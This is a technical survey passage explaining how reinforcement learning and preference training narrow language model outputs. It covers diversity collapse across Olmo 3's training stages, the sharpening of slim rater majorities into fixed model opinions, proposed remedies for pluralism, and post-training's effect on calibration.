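In reinforcement learning the model generates its own data, so what it tends to produce now affects what it learns next. The previous section gave a formula by Sinha and colleagues for how the probabilities of two answers drift apart when training maximises average reward alone. To derive it, let A and B be two correct answers with a reward of 1, and let C be a wrong answer with a reward of 0. Each answer has its own logit, and the probabilities are p_A, p_B and p_C. The average reward is then p_A + p_B, which equals 1 − p_C.

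1. Raise A's logit by a tiny amount. A's probability grows at the rate p_A · (1 − p_A), and the other two shrink in proportion to their size. The average reward therefore rises at the rate p_A · p_C. Gradient ascent moves each logit at exactly the rate at which doing so improves the objective, so A's logit rises at the rate p_A · p_C.
2. By the same reasoning, B's logit rises at the rate p_B · p_C.
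3. The logarithm of p_A/p_B equals A's logit minus B's. It therefore changes at the rate (p_A − p_B) · p_C.

If A is ahead, its lead therefore grows for as long as any probability remains on the wrong answer. The equations have an exact solution, which makes it possible to see how far the drift goes. Starting from the earlier example's 50% for A, 30% for B and 20% for C, they give:

| Wrong answer C | Answer A | Answer B | Ratio of A to B |
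|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 30% | 1.7 |
| 5% | 66% | 29% | 2.3 |
| 1% | 78% | 21% | 3.8 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 9.5% | 9.5 |
| 0.01% | 96.5% | 3.5% | 28 |

If training ran forever, B would disappear, but each tenfold cut in the wrong answer's probability takes roughly ten times as long as the one before, so the lower rows take a very long time to reach. A developer who stopped training when 1% of answers were wrong would still see B in about one in five replies.

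GRPO slows down less because it divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group, which is small when nearly every answer is right. With 1% of answers wrong, a correct answer in a large group gets an advantage of about 0.1, compared with 0.01 without the division.

Alignment researchers had suspected for some time that the update rule contributes to mode collapse. *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* (2023) describes a model that receives a reward of 10 for saying "pizza" and 11 for saying "cookies". A standard algorithm keeps reinforcing "cookies" until the model says almost nothing else, despite the small difference in reward. The post proposes a changed update that would settle at 73% cookies and 27% pizza, which matches the KL-penalised target at β = 1 when the reference model gives both words equal probability.

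### Chance can separate two equal answers

The formula predicts no drift when A and B are equally likely. But an algorithm sees only a small sample of answers at each step, and a group of eight might contain five As, two Bs and one wrong answer. Each correct answer has the same advantage, so A's logit gets two and a half times the push that B's gets. The next group will probably contain more As than Bs, and A's lead can then grow in the way just described.

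*Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (Li, Galhotra and Cardie, 2026) simulated a policy choosing among 300 possible responses, including two groups of 20 correct ones that represented two ways of solving a problem. Each group began with about 48% of the probability. In 50 runs at each of three sample sizes, the two groups' probabilities moved progressively apart, generally by more when the algorithm drew fewer samples per step. With unlimited samples, they would have stayed equal.

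A larger set of 900 runs tested whether a method that had fallen behind could recover. All used a KL penalty with β at 0.01 or 0.05, and some started with unequal groups. In 832 runs (92.4%), one method became so rare within the first 1,000 steps that a batch would contain less than one example of it on average. The method rose back above that threshold within the next 200 updates in only 2.6% of those runs. For batches of eight, the threshold is a probability of 12.5%, so a method that falls below it has not necessarily disappeared, but in the typical run its probability kept falling to nearly zero.

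The simulation probably exaggerates the danger for language models. Each of its 300 responses had a separate logit, so reinforcing one did not help the others. In a real network, two solutions to the same problem share most of their words and many of their steps, so reinforcing one can help the other. Li and colleagues also trained real models with half a billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and the results were milder. In the smaller model, GRPO raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 20.9% to 24.8% with one try per problem, but only from 44.2% to 45.4% with eight. We would expect this if training mostly made the model choose more reliably among solutions it could already find.

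Diversity can keep falling even after a model answers every training problem correctly. Wang and colleagues found this in a route-finding task, using a simpler form of policy gradient than GRPO. Their method gives every correct answer a reward of 1 and doesn't subtract the average reward. Without a KL penalty, each update is then equivalent to SFT on the correct answers the model has just produced. Adding a KL penalty preserved diversity but sometimes reduced accuracy. Under GRPO, the narrowing should largely stop once every answer in a group passes, because there are no differences in reward to learn from.

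Something like genetic drift in a small population explains the continued fall. Suppose a model is evenly split between two correct answers, and after each round it copies the proportions in a batch of ten of its own replies. A batch may well come out six to four. The model then has a 60–40 split, and nothing pulls it back toward even. The chance that two replies differ shrinks by an average of 10% per round, and eventually only one answer is left. Real updates move the model much less than a full copy would, so the process is slower.

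Huang and colleagues tested a more surprising prediction of the same theory, that penalising every sample equally reduces entropy overall. The penalties should usually flatten the distribution, because common answers receive most of them. But the theory also predicts occasional sharp drops in entropy that more than cancel these gains, and they observed such drops.

### Following variety through Olmo 3

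These mechanisms could operate at any stage, and earlier studies reached different conclusions about which stage matters most. Some attributed repetitive stories to DPO, while others attributed the loss of variety to the reward step in creative tasks or to SFT in reasoning. The most detailed comparison so far is *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026). It used Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers published the model after every stage of training, along with the data.

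They tested 13 versions, all with 7 billion parameters. One was the base model, and the others came from three lines of training:

- Think, a reasoning model. Its SFT data were about 2.3 million worked solutions written by just two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and then RLVR followed, the latter with no KL penalty.
- Instruct, which answers without long working. Its SFT stage used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, and DPO and the same RLVR stage followed.
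- RL-Zero, six versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with different kinds of reward.

Each version wrote 16 answers to every prompt in 15 sets of tasks, covering summarisation, code, reasoning, instruction following, stories and contested topics. The main measure was semantic diversity, the average distance between the answers' embeddings. The researchers removed the reasoning models' working before measuring this, so the figures cover only final answers.

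| Line of training | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change at RL | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | −7 | 93% |

All figures are percentages of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks. In both full recipes, diversity fell most during SFT, the stage whose objective is supposed to be mass-covering.

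The Instruct line's SFT stage started from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model, and raised diversity from 38% of the base level to about 62%. The same loss function had removed most of the variety when two teachers wrote the data, but restored some of it when the data came from more sources. This is hard to reconcile with any account in which the direction of the KL divergence decides the outcome. It fits the idea that the model moves toward the distribution of its data, although retraining a collapsed model on almost any new data might restore some variety.

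DPO's effect also depended on the training that came before it. It removed 23 points from Instruct but only 4 from Think, which had little variety left. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that in a collapsed model the preferred and rejected answers are both close to the model's usual answer, so comparing them provides only a weak training signal.

The models lost variety mostly in meaning rather than wording. Karouzos and colleagues estimated the effective number of distinct answers with the Vendi score, which is 1 when all 16 answers are the same and 16 when they have nothing in common. The score fell from about 3.4 in the base model to 1.8 in the finished models. On stories, Think's vocabulary became far more varied (a score for distinct phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80), while the average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A count of distinct words would have shown this as a gain in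 diversity, so the commenter who distrusted token entropy in 2023 had a point.

Diversity also stayed about as low as before when the researchers made Think answer without its reasoning, though accuracy fell by 8% to 32% on the six tasks with checkable answers.

### Reading the reinforcement learning result

The 93% figure for RL-Zero is weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves variety, because these models also improved much less than Think and Instruct. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model was right 56% of the time on a single attempt. The RL-Zero models scored between 50% and 61%, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. A model that still behaves much like its base model will keep most of its variety. Among the RL-Zero models, the one rewarded for following formatting instructions kept 99% of base diversity, and those rewarded for working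 code kept 88%.

Reinforcement learning had a larger effect on Instruct when tested on GSM8K, where it removed 37% of the base model's diversity. This was the largest loss in any single stage other than SFT.

Karouzos and colleagues suggest that dropping the KL penalty lets a model recover answers that earlier stages suppressed, but their evidence is weak. Think and Instruct went through the same RLVR stage without a penalty, and average diversity rose by 4 points in one and fell by 5 in the other. Wang and colleagues found instead that the penalty preserved diversity in their small route-finding model. These results may be compatible, because a penalty that keeps a model close to an already collapsed reference model preserves very little diversity. On present evidence, though, removing the penalty is not a reliable way to restore variety.

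### Wrong answers removed, right answers lost

Some of the lost diversity is no loss to users, because it came from mistakes. If a base model gets half its answers wrong, its mistakes will vary, and a model that stops making them becomes both less diverse and more useful. To separate this effect from a loss of variety among correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity twice on the six checkable tasks, once among all 16 answers and once among only the correct ones.

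Suppose the average distance between all answers falls from 0.30 to 0.10, and the distance between correct answers falls from 0.20 to 0.08. The total drop is 0.20, and 0.12 of it remains after setting the mistakes aside, so 60% of the loss counts as genuine narrowing. The actual shares varied a great deal:

| Task | Share of the loss that was genuine narrowing |
|---|---|
| Following checkable instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
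| Mathematics (three sets) | 57–64% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | under 10% |

So the claim that post-training merely removes errors is nearly true for HumanEval and mostly false for IFEval. Even the HumanEval figure may overstate the support for this claim, because embeddings made for ordinary text capture differences between programs only crudely. When the researchers compared the programs' structure instead, Think's correct solutions were much alike. The method also needs at least two correct answers to a prompt, which the base model produces less often on hard problems, so the comparison may lean toward easy problems with one obvious solution.

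Comparing models at equal accuracy avoids some of these difficulties. On algebra problems, Think without its working and the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics were both about 49% accurate, but the RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse. Taking the most common of 16 answers improved the RL-Zero model's accuracy by 15% and Think's by 7%. The two models differ in much more than diversity, but the pattern held across the mathematics tasks.

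Narrowing has a practical drawback even when a model is usually right. Think solved 87.7% of HumanEval problems on the first attempt, and Instruct solved 81.2%. With 16 attempts, Instruct overtook Think, 98.2% to 95.7%, because Think's further attempts tended to repeat its first. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, majority voting made every model less accurate because the most frequent answer was too often the misconception.

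The study is limited to one model family at one fairly small size, and the lines of training differ in more than their SFT data. Think and Instruct also had different preference data, and they are not independent, since one began from the other. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with top-p at 0.95, so an answer that never appeared may still have had a usable probability at temperature 1.

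The most relevant figure for values comes from PRISM, a set of prompts that Karouzos and colleagues used to test whether a model imposes a single perspective on contested topics. The Think model lost 78% of the base model's diversity on these prompts, one of the steepest drops on any task. Because the prompts have no answer key, nobody can tell how much of the lost diversity was errors and how much was good answers.

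The figure also doesn't measure opinions directly. Two replies that take opposite sides on an issue can lie close together in an embedding because they share a subject, tone and layout. A second test, which used a classifier to judge whether one reply contradicts another, gave a different result. Think's replies still contradicted each other more often than they agreed, while Instruct's did not. Think may have kept several real positions under a uniform style, or it may have been inconsistent. Karouzos and colleagues could not determine which, and neither measure shows which viewpoints disappeared.

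## How a small majority becomes the model's fixed opinion

The mathematics of preference training implies that the majority's viewpoints are the most likely to survive. When people disagree about two answers, a reward model can learn the exact split, but training with a small β can still make the model give the majority's answer almost every time, even when the majority is modest.

### From 60–40 to 98–2

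Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work out the case of two answers, A and B, when a share p of raters prefers A. They assume the usual way of training a reward model, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers A depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(A) − R(B)]))

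With enough comparisons, the reward model settles on the gap that reproduces the raters' split, which is ln[p/(1 − p)]. If 60% of raters prefer A, the gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Putting this into the earlier formula for the ratio of two answers gives

G(A)/G(B) = [π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)] · [p/(1 − p)]^(1/β)

Suppose the reference model gives both answers equal probability. At β = 1 the ratio is 1.5, so the target gives A 60% of the time, as the raters would. At β = 0.1 the ratio is 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58, and A's probability is 98%.

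| Raters who prefer A | A's probability at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Slocum and colleagues put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. The table applies to both RLHF and DPO because they have the same optimum. The same sharpening can make a model overconfident on factual questions, and it also occurs when there are more than two answers. In one of their examples, 55% of people think the best way to reduce inequality is a higher minimum wage, and the other 45% are split among three other policies. If the reference model gives all four policies equal probability and β = 0.1, the target probability of answering with the minimum wage is more than 99.99%.

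In all of these cases, the reward gap encodes the 60–40 split exactly, so a more accurate reward model would not help. The split disappears only when the policy is trained against that gap with a weak penalty.

Whether the result is bad depends on why the raters disagreed. If all of them slightly prefer A and 40% slipped or guessed, always giving A is the right response to noisy data. But always giving A erases the minority's view if 60% of raters firmly hold one moral view and 40% firmly hold another. Both situations produce the same reward gap. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, 2025) note that comparisons without rater identities cannot reveal the underlying groups, because infinitely many mixtures of people would produce the same percentages. Real data probably contain both kinds of disagreement. Raters disagree on 37% of comparisons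 in HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset, and Slocum and colleagues cite work that attributes much of this disagreement to random error.

### Paying separately for variety

The remedy that Slocum and colleagues propose, Soft Preference Learning, starts from the fact that the KL penalty does two jobs. It is the difference between two quantities:

KL(π‖π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π)

The cross-entropy H(π, π_ref) is high when the policy writes texts that the reference model finds unlikely. The entropy H(π) is high when the policy spreads its probability over many answers. The ordinary objective gives both terms the same weight, β. Soft Preference Learning gives the entropy its own weight, α, and maximises

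average reward + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

The target becomes proportional to π_ref(y)^(β/α) · exp(R(y)/α). In the two-answer case, where the reference gives both answers equal probability, the odds are now 1.5^(1/α), so α = 1 restores the 60–40 split for any β.

Setting β = 1 in the ordinary objective would also restore the split, but only because the reference model was evenly split. Suppose the reference model instead gives A 10% of the time, although 60% of raters prefer A. Ordinary training then gives A 14% of the time at β = 1 and 87% at β = 0.1. Soft Preference Learning with α = 1 and β = 0.1 gives A 55% of the time, much closer to the raters' 60%.

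The method can lower quality because its formula treats a bad answer like a minority opinion. If 80% of raters prefer a good explanation to a poor one, α = 1 keeps the poor one at about 20%. A large α also flattens the reference model's distribution over whole texts. A model that reached the exact optimum would then produce mostly gibberish, since meaningless texts vastly outnumber sensible ones. The trained models did not do this, probably because their DPO-style loss only compares pairs of real answers. But their quality fell as α rose, and the best results came from values between β and 1.

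Slocum and colleagues tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter model with β = 0.1. The method gave a better trade-off than raising the sampling temperature of a DPO model on all nine pairings of a quality measure with a diversity measure. It gave a better trade-off than DPO with filters that cut off unlikely tokens on six of the nine. On the hardest GSM8K problems, it solved 58% within 128 attempts, compared with 49% for DPO and 54% for DPO at a slightly raised temperature. On easy problems with a single attempt, however, it solved 24%, compared with 34% for DPO.

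They also collected 32 open-ended replies to each of 60 political statements. With α twice β, the stances varied more than under DPO, and the text stayed coherent. A DPO model reached similar variety only at a temperature of 1.4, where its replies became fragments of code and foreign words. The test measured how widely the stances varied, but not whether their distribution resembled that of any population.

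### Training a model toward one side

The two-answer formula covers a single prompt, so it cannot predict whether a trained opinion will spread to new topics or whether the model will still argue the other side on request. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) studied both questions in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* by deliberately training models toward one side of a value.

They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable actions. The questions cover six dimensions from Geert Hofstede's framework for comparing national cultures. One dimension runs from collectivism to individualism. Another runs from tolerance of uncertainty to a preference for structure, as in a question about whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open.

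The researchers trained a separate copy of a model toward each pole, which makes 12 runs for each model and training setting. They applied SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF to Llama-3.1. They kept all questions about work and family out of training, along with a third of the questions on other topics, and used these to measure three things:

- Default stance: given a neutral prompt, how often does the model favour the trained pole's action?
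- Steerability: the prompt states a principle, such as putting individual autonomy first, and orders the model to follow it without exception. A question counts only if the model picks the matching action for both poles.
- Recognition: the prompt asks which action fits the principle better. Again, the model has to be right for both poles.

They also removed the answer options, let the model reply in its own words, and had another language model rate the stance of each reply from 1 to 7. The table gives the average ratings for Llama-3.1 under SFT. The last column covers an additional round of training on recognition questions.

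| Measure | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows either side when told to | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises the answer for either side | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Default stance in prose (4 = neutral, 7 = trained side) | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Follows the requested side in prose (4 = ignores it, 7 = fully) | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

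The default changed quickly. Although training covered only specific situations, the SFT models learned a general preference that extended to topics absent from training. On questions about work and family, they chose the trained side 99% of the time and could be instructed to take either side on only about 1% of questions.

Multiple-choice results alone make the models' loss of the view that training opposed look more complete than it was. When told to argue for that view in prose, the final models still scored 5.12, down from 6.28 but on the requested side of neutral. The same models almost never picked the action matching that view from a list of two.

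### When the training labels disagree

A one-sided default is expected after SFT on one-sided labels, because the training target is also one-sided. The RLHF runs are closer to the 60–40 problem because some of them used divided preferences. In those runs, each question had a single label, and the researchers flipped the labels on a random 25% or 45% of questions before training the reward model.

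At β = 0.001, the final models favoured the majority's side on 92% of held-out questions when the labels were unanimous, 93% when they were split 75–25, and 70% when they were split 55–45. Disagreement in a quarter of the labels therefore made no visible difference. The reward models had generalised from the majority's labels and scored the majority's side higher on at least 83% of new questions.

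These reward models were much less exact than the theory assumes. For a 75–25 split, the Bradley–Terry formula implies a gap of 1.10, but the median gaps were between 0.03 and 0.26 after only six or seven training steps. Even a gap of 0.03 still gives odds of about 10¹³ to 1 at β = 0.001. For the 55–45 split, the formula implies a gap of 0.20, but the medians were 0.01 or less. The reward models often scored the minority's side higher, which explains why the default moved less. A poor reward model may therefore weaken the effect of a very slim majority, but only because many questions are then decided almost at random.

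The default changed less under a stronger penalty (a higher β). With unanimous labels, the share of questions on which the model favoured the trained side rose from 52% at β = 0.2 to 90% at β = 0.02. Most of the RLHF models put less than half of their total probability on the two answer letters, so these percentages often compare two replies that the model would rarely give. The trend also held in prose, where the default moved from 4.42 at β = 0.2 to 6.16 at β = 0.001. Steerability in prose fell during training at every setting, and it did not follow β in the same way, since some of the runs with the strongest penalties ended with the lowest scores.

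The two effects were easier to tell apart with DPO. GPT-4.1 mini's default collapsed almost completely at every value of β, while steerability fell below 25% at β = 0.05 but stayed above 80% at β = 2.

### Does the model forget the other view?

A model might fail to follow an instruction because it cannot identify which answer fits, or because it can but gives the other answer anyway. Dierking and colleagues found that most steering failures occurred on questions where the model also failed to identify the fitting answer. Much less often, the model identified the fitting answer but didn't give it, as would be expected if it were refusing to comply.

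But the low recognition score seems to reflect a habit of picking one kind of option more than a loss of knowledge about what the other side believes. A model that guessed at random would be right for both poles about a quarter of the time, while the trained models were right for both only 11% of the time. To score below chance, they must have been choosing the trained side's action on most questions, whichever principle the prompt named. The prose results also support this reading.

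For the recognition training, the researchers started from the collapsed Llama-3.1 models and trained them only on questions asking which action matches a stated principle, with both poles represented. Recognition and steerability both recovered after a small number of updates, too quickly for the models to have relearned six cultural dimensions from nothing. The models kept their trained default on at least 92% of questions in ten of the twelve runs, and on 74% and 35% in the other two.

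The recognition and steering prompts have nearly the same wording, so part of the recovery may come from practice with the format. The improvement in prose is better evidence that something more general returned, although some of the retrained models wrote many unusable answers, and in one run only 21% were valid. Dierking and colleagues do not claim that losing recognition causes the loss of steerability.

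In their second dataset, steerability and recognition did not move together, which is a reason for caution. They trained models on the majority positions of either very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans, using questions from Pew surveys. Steerability fell from 46% to 31%, as before, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%. Recognition training helped here too, raising steerability to 66% while the default stayed at 90%.

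### Setting the mix of views directly

Recognition training leaves the default one-sided. For questions on which the default itself should vary, Dierking and colleagues propose adding a term to the objective. The developer chooses a target mix q, such as half the answers for each side, and training maximises

average reward − β · KL(π‖π_ref) − λ · KL(p‖q)

Here p is the mix of perspectives in the policy's answers, and λ is the weight on matching the target mix. They prove that the optimum changes only how often each perspective appears. Among answers that express the same perspective, relative probabilities stay as they would be under ordinary reward training. The mix itself is a compromise between ordinary training and the target:

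p(s) ∝ p_RLHF(s)^(β/(β+λ)) · q(s)^(λ/(β+λ))

In the 60–40 case, with an even reference, an even target and λ = 1, adding the new term gives A 59% at β = 0.1, compared with 98% under ordinary training. Lowering β toward zero raises A's share only to 60%. The new term is also a reverse KL divergence, but its target is varied.

The practical version, stance-distribution matching, uses one language-model judge to decide which prompts involve the chosen value and another to place each answer on the seven-point scale. Training then pushes the distribution of scores toward the target. In two preliminary runs, the researchers rewarded one pole of one dimension and set a target mix on another. In the first run, they rewarded the competitive pole, and its default probability rose from 43% to 97%. The KL divergence from the target mix on attitudes to authority fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second,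 the rewarded pole's default probability rose from 82% to 91% and the divergence fell from 1.12 to 0.67, mostly because the model gave fewer neutral answers.

At least in these two runs, a developer can increase reward on one value while moving the model's stances on another closer to a chosen mix. But the method pools the scores from all relevant prompts, so a model could meet an even target by always taking one side on half the questions and the other side on the rest. Someone who repeated a question would then still get the same answer. The researchers did not test whether the method preserves steerability.

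### Three different aims

Halpern and colleagues distinguish three ideas of how a model should handle disagreement, and a target mix suits only the first. Suppose 60% of a population wants to ban cars from city centres. A model that matches the population supports the ban in 60% of its conversations and opposes it in 40%. A model that presents several views sets out both positions in every reply. A steerable model argues for whichever position the user requests.

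A model can succeed at one of these aims and fail at the others. If it presents both sides every time, its answers will show almost no variety across repeated samples. If it matches the population, each user gets one opinion chosen at random. That is more useful to a researcher simulating a survey than to a voter trying to decide.

Halpern and colleagues suggest training a small set of weighted reward functions instead of one. They choose the weights so that, for any two answers, the combined weight of the reward functions preferring the first matches the share of raters who prefer it. Each reward function then trains its own policy. In the 60–40 case, reward functions that favour A would hold 60% of the weight, and a small β could sharpen each policy without erasing the minority's preference. A developer can use the same policies in three ways: sample from them in proportion to their weights,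 combine their answers, or let the user pick one. The drawback is that the developer has to train and run several models.

To match a population's opinions, Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on the full spread of answers to US opinion surveys. On unseen questions, the average distance between the model's distribution and the public's fell from 0.22 to 0.13. Choosing the best single sampling temperature reduced the distance only to 0.17, because temperature cannot change which answer is most likely. The survey training also made the model less accurate on a test of general knowledge. Similar training on game show answers caused another copy of the model to tell jokes without punchlines.

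In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to present several views in one answer, rewarding it for covering a list of reference perspectives and for keeping its own perspectives distinct. Its average coverage score was 46.7, while the untrained model scored 27.2 when explicitly asked for several perspectives. They used GRPO with an ordinary KL penalty, so the usual objective can produce pluralistic answers if the reward favours them. A language model generated the reference perspectives and people then reviewed them, and the model would get no reward for views missing from that list.

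A developer may be able to make a model follow a requested view without training it. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) put example questions in the prompt with the answers a given country would favour. They inferred those answers without human labels, by searching for the set in which each answer best predicts the others. With these examples, Llama-3.1-70B predicted a country's most common survey answer 71.7% of the time, compared with 71.2% when the examples came from real survey results. The gains were uneven, with no significant improvement for Nigeria or Russia and a decline for Brazil. The test also counts only each country's most common answer as correct, so it repeats the majority problem within each country.

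### The case for a narrow default

For some requests, a developer should want the model to follow the majority's preference as close to always as possible. If 5% of raters preferred answers that help people build weapons, a model that matched the raters' proportions would give such help 50,000 times in a million requests.

The leading developers' published value documents combine a small core of requirements with broad freedom elsewhere. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which describes how Claude models should behave, sets firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. When aims conflict, it generally puts safety first, meaning not undermining appropriate human oversight, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) also sets firm boundaries. Within them, models should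 serve what people value and ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of what that is.

A narrow default has further advantages. Users with the same request get the same treatment, and the model has a sensible response when the prompt provides no context. Sharpening can also remove rater error, as Slocum and colleagues acknowledge. When a developer writes its choices down, outsiders can criticise them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes the related argument that capable and widely used systems need a clear public framework for their behaviour.

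These arguments support defaults that someone chose for a reason, not opinions that became fixed because 55% of raters preferred them or a reward model scored them 0.01 higher. They also don't justify most of the narrowing on contested topics, such as one Olmo 3 model's 78% loss of diversity on the PRISM prompts, unless the developer can say which views it meant to remove and why.

They also don't justify making a model less steerable within the permitted range. Dierking and colleagues give the example of a model that suggests a recipe with animal products by default. This is harmless if the model switches when the user mentions being vegan, but it is a failure if the model can't. A developer that treats instructions as the best guide to what people value needs a model that can follow them even when they call for views that training did not favour.

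The same ability matters for the narrow core, because a model following a written constitution or specification has to work out which principle applies and which answer satisfies it. One-sided training damaged a simple version of this ability. DPO with a strong penalty largely avoided the damage and recognition training largely reversed it, so the damage is not a necessary result of giving a model a firm default.

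## How post-training changes a model's confidence

The sharpening that turns a 60–40 split among raters into a 98–2 split among answers also happens on factual questions. It is easier to measure there because researchers can compare the model's confidence with how often its answers are correct.

### Measuring calibration

The usual measure of how far a model's confidence departs from its accuracy is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and compute

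ECE = Σ (n_b/N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total, and the other two terms are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with an average confidence of 95% and gets 48 of them (80%) right. It gives 40 more with an average confidence of 55% and gets 22 (55%) right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

A low ECE does not guarantee that a model's confidence is useful. A model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every question has an ECE of zero, but its confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Many studies therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. ECE can also improve without any change in the model's confidence. If a model always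 reports 98% confidence and its accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, its ECE falls from 0.48 to 0.38.

### Probability, agreement and stated confidence

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of confidence. The first is the probability the network gives an answer. On a multiple-choice question this is the probability of the token A, B, C or D, but it is harder to measure for longer answers, because the probability of one answer is split between different texts, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". The second is agreement, which a researcher measures by sampling the same question many times, grouping the replies by meaning and taking the share in the largest group. The third is stated confidence, which is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is.

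At temperature 1, agreement among samples estimates the total probability of all the texts that share a meaning, so training that sharpens the policy raises both probability and agreement. But training can change stated confidence independently of the answer, because words like "90% sure" are themselves part of the reply.

### Why reward pressure makes a model overconfident

Take a class of two-option questions that the model cannot tell apart. Option A is right in 70% of them, and a calibrated model gives A a probability of 70%. Training then rewards a correct answer with 1 and a wrong one with 0, with β = 0.1. Since the model has to treat all these questions alike, only the average rewards matter, and they are 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. The formula for the ratio of two answers gives

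(0.7/0.3) · exp[(0.7 − 0.3)/0.1] ≈ 127

The optimum therefore puts about 99.2% on A, which is still right only 70% of the time.

This is an improvement as measured by the objective. A model that answers A 70% of the time is right on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of its attempts, while one that answers A 99.2% of the time is right on 69.7%. Supervised training on the correct answers would have kept the probability of A at 70%, because the average log loss is 0.61 nats at 70% and 1.46 at 99.2%. A developer could also have reached 70% accuracy by keeping the calibrated model and always taking its most likely answer.

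Ma and colleagues prove more generally that when a model is overconfident and its confidence is positively related to correctness, the update that improves accuracy conflicts with the update that improves calibration. In the example, going back to 70% on A would lower accuracy by almost 12 points. But the conflict exists only if people read confidence from the answer probabilities, since a model could instead answer A every time and say that it is 70% sure.

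### From GPT-4 to current models

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known historical example. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and compared the probability the model gave each answer letter with how often that letter was right. The pretrained model was "highly calibrated", but post-training made its calibration significantly worse. The pretrained and RLHF versions scored about equally well across the multiple-choice exams OpenAI tried. The calibration results cover only one model and do not separate the stages of post-training.

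*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reprints the chart and explains why pretraining should produce calibration. If a pretrained model were overconfident, simply rescaling its probabilities would lower its loss, and training should already have made that change. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extend the argument from tokens to meanings. To lower its confidence in the answer "Paris", a model has to adjust the probability of every wording of that answer. It can do so only if it can estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give that answer. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expected pretrained models to be calibrated on questions they answer directly, but not necessarily on problems that require long reasoning.

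They checked this in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, drawing 50 answers per question at temperature 1. Pretrained models, even the smallest, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. When these models reasoned step by step through school mathematics, they became underconfident, because the most common answer was almost always right but made up only a weak plurality of the answers drawn.

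Instruction-tuned models were often overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B to find which training stage was responsible. The pretrained and SFT versions were much better calibrated than the one that had also gone through DPO. Slocum and colleagues likewise found that their DPO model was less calibrated on TruthfulQA and MMLU than the SFT model it started from. Models they trained with extra weight on entropy soon became better calibrated than the SFT model, at similar accuracy. Both studies followed versions of the Zephyr recipe, so they are not fully independent. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also found DPO the worst calibrated of the methods it compared.

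SFT reduced the variety of Olmo 3's outputs far more than these results would suggest. The two findings are compatible, because a model can write much the same essay every time and still assign sensible probabilities to the possible answers to a trivia question. However, *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed one Llama 3.1 model through its training stages and found that SFT already narrowed the model's choice of first token. Preference training then widened the top token's lead, including on wrong answers.

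In their main experiment, they asked five pretrained models and the instruction-tuned version of each 22,267 factual questions. ECE was between 0.017 and 0.097 for the pretrained models and between 0.262 and 0.400 for the tuned ones. They also counted wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. The pretrained models each gave between 38 and 104 such answers, and the tuned models each gave between 560 and 2,061.

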